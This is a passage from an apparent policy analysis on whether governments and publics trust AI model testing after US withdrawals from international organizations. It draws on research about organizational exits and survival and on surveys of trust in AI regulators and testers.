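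*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that withdrawal from an international organization is associated with worse ratings of a country's political risk and lower investor confidence. Withdrawal also reduces the country's chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council and makes other states less likely to sign treaties with it. The material costs of leaving economic organizations were usually small, partly because governments tend to choose exits they can afford.

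The risk ratings seem to conflict with Schmidt's conclusion that outsiders don't react. Analysts who rate political risk aren't party to any treaty, yet their view of the departing country got worse. This may be because analysts are paid to revise their opinions, while a foreign ministry with no stake in a treaty has little reason to respond. An official deciding whether to rely on an American AI test is in some ways more like the analysts, because both have to judge how reliable someone else is.

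But something other than an exit may have lowered the ratings. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that countries tend to leave when their policies have moved away from other members' policies, or when their power is declining. Either could make a country look riskier even if it stayed. Any simple study of trust in CAISI would have the same problem, because much else in American AI policy changed in the year of the 66 exits.

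About half of the countries that withdraw from international organizations eventually return, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), although a 2024 paper by the same researchers put the share at 40 percent. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 1983, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. In 2025 it announced that it would leave a third time. A partner might sensibly expect American membership of such bodies to change with the president.

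The number 66 also exaggerates the break in formal commitments. Only six of the bodies on Trump's list meet the researchers' definition of an international organization, and some of the others don't have states as members. One of these is the United Nations University, which published the 2026 brief and so has an interest in the subject. Six is still a lot, since the United States had left 18 such organizations in its history, and never more than two in one year.

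### Whether a group can survive losing a member

The Network's survival matters for AI testing because its members can check one another's work. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 international organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 ceased to exist. They estimated how a withdrawal changed an organization's risk of ceasing to exist the following year, accounting for differences such as region, purpose and size.

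Withdrawals in general made no clear difference to an organization's risk of dying, but when a founding member left, the risk was about five times as high. The coefficient was 1.664 (standard error 0.669), and e^1.664 is about 5.3. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 20 times, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

Organizations seemed more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. The coefficient was about −37, which is so extreme that probably no organization in the data died in the year after such an exit. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how much such an exit protects an organization, if at all.

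The United States is a founding member of the Network and its most powerful member, so the two findings lead to opposite conclusions. If it left, other members might follow. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left within five years. They may have been following Britain or may have shared its complaints. The Network costs its members little and Britain coordinates it, so it would probably survive an American exit but lose access to many of the most important models.

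### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Public opinion affects whether governments can rely on each other's tests, since a minister who accepts an American result may have to defend it to voters. The broadest survey, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), covers 25 countries. According to IT-Online, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 of them between January 8 and April 26, 2025, and surveyed Americans separately.

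According to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), people could say they had "a lot of", "some", "not too much" or "no" trust in each government's ability to regulate AI. The medians below count the first two answers as trust and the last two as distrust.

| Regulator | Median share who trust it | Median share who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
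| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The European Union's lead comes only partly from Europeans trusting their own institutions. Pew Research Center found that median trust in the EU was 54 percent in the nine member countries surveyed and 48 percent elsewhere. It also found that people's trust in their own country varied far more, from 22 percent in Greece to 89 percent in India.

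These figures can't show that American withdrawals lowered trust. Pew started interviewing before Trump took office and was still interviewing when the United States declined to sign the Paris statement in February. The 66 withdrawals came the following year. There was also only one survey, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. People may have been judging America's lack of AI laws, its president or its technology companies.

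Trust varies with political identity. In the United States, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican-leaning people trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and Democratic-leaning people. Abroad, people on the right and European supporters of right-wing populist parties trusted the United States more than others did. An exit could therefore lower trust among some foreigners and raise it among others.

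Wording and timing can also change the result a good deal. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* reported that 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. That is lower than the figure for either party's supporters in Pew's survey.

Announcing withdrawal from an international agreement may have little effect on public opinion outside the leader's own party. Arias and Bassan-Nygate (2026) argue that American withdrawals are most likely to weaken Republicans' support for particular kinds of cooperation, while public support around the world remains largely intact. Their evidence concerns agreements such as the Paris climate accord. Far fewer people have heard of an AI testing network, so a country's departure from one is even less likely to change public opinion.

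### Whom people trust to judge a model

Pew asked only whether people trust governments to regulate AI, which is different from believing their test results. Someone might trust the European Union to write sensible rules but doubt that its small AI Office can find a hidden flaw. An American who dislikes the Trump administration's decisions might still believe a score that CAISI engineers measured.

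Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, comes somewhat closer to measuring trust in AI testing. Most Americans favored testing by independent experts, though that doesn't mean they would believe the results. Most also favored developing AI together with other countries. Fifty-eight percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans wanted to work with a large group of allies, but only 19 percent of Republicans wanted the United States to work alone. The survey ran from April 25 to May 5, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*. It also found that 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

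Americans have less faith in companies. In a separate Gallup survey of 3,007 adults in May 2025, 31 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, up from 21 percent in 2023, but only 3 percent chose "a lot". The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, asked Americans who should decide how very advanced AI develops. International scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations all ranked above the companies that build it. This suggests an international testing body might start with some public goodwill, though an advocacy group's poll deserves extra caution.

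Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports the survey question that comes closest to measuring trust in a test. Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, the week after the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 30 percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic. The other 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

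About two-thirds of people with an opinion preferred the government. But respondents could choose only between the government and Anthropic, whose product was in dispute, and the question did not mention CAISI. People who chose the government may have distrusted Anthropic more than they trusted any official tester.

Verasight reports that 89 percent of respondents in the same survey supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. Most Americans seem to have firm views on whether these models should be tested, but many fewer have a view on whose tests to believe.
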